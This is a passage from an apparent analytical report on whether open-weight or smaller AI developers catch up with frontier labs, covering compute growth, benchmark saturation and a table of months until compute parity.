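The gap between the large developer and the small one peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the difference in their spending becomes very large. The large developer has less and less loss left to remove, while the small one keeps improving through better chips and methods. Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap therefore changes little if the large developer stops increasing its investment after five years.

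Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best scores on MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge test. But when the researchers grouped open-weight models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. They also doubt that the argument holds when models learn from reinforcement learning or their own synthetic data, which can teach skills beyond predicting human text. This limitation is serious because much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning.

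*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, from the same research group, offers the strongest reply. It proves that the gap must eventually vanish on any measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score or a chess player's win rate. On a measure without a maximum, the gap generally vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log(C)), where C is compute. An index that rises linearly with log compute grows much faster than that. At a slope of 12, the small developer would fall behind by another 6.6 ECI points every year. On time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues' estimate implies that the large developer's model could handle tasks 5.7 times as long after three years.

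Whether the small developer catches up therefore depends on what users need. The researchers compare two software engineers. One checks an agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so the best model's advantage fades as every model approaches 100% accuracy. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will always benefit from a stronger model. Many dangerous abilities resemble the first engineer's task, because a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to reliably help with an attack.

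If better methods require ever more compute for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues argue, and the largest companies run most of those experiments, then a halt in those companies' spending would also slow small developers.

### If frontier compute stopped growing

Suppose that closed developers stop increasing their training compute while an open-weight developer with a tenth as much increases its own fourfold a year. The time until they have equal compute is

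log(10) / log(4) = 1.66 years

or about 20 months. If the frontier grows too, the denominator becomes the logarithm of the ratio between the two growth rates.

| Yearly growth at the frontier | Follower's yearly growth | Months until compute is equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 20 |
| None | 2-fold | 40 |
| 1.5-fold | 4-fold | 28 |
| 2-fold | 4-fold | 40 |
| 4-fold | 4-fold | Never |

Catching up would be fairly cheap in the first case. A follower whose training run costs $20 million today would need about $115 million for a run ten times as large 20 months later, if chips keep improving 1.4-fold a year. If both groups had equally good methods, their models would then be equally capable. Open-weight developers could catch up sooner if they trained more efficiently, or later if closed developers kept their best methods secret.

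The calculation assumes that whatever stops the leaders doesn't stop the follower. A shortage of investors' money or of chips could easily affect both, and the follower might have more trouble competing for scarce chips. The follower would have a better chance of continuing if the leaders stopped because their data centres couldn't support a larger training run, since its own smaller run would still fit in existing ones.

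A falling slope would help open-weight models even if nobody changed their spending. A model trained with a tenth of the compute trails by 12 points if the slope is 12, but by only 4 points if the slope is 4. A plateau in either compute or the slope would therefore help open-weight models catch up. Rising costs alone have the opposite effect, because closed developers can keep paying for larger runs after many open-weight developers have to stop.
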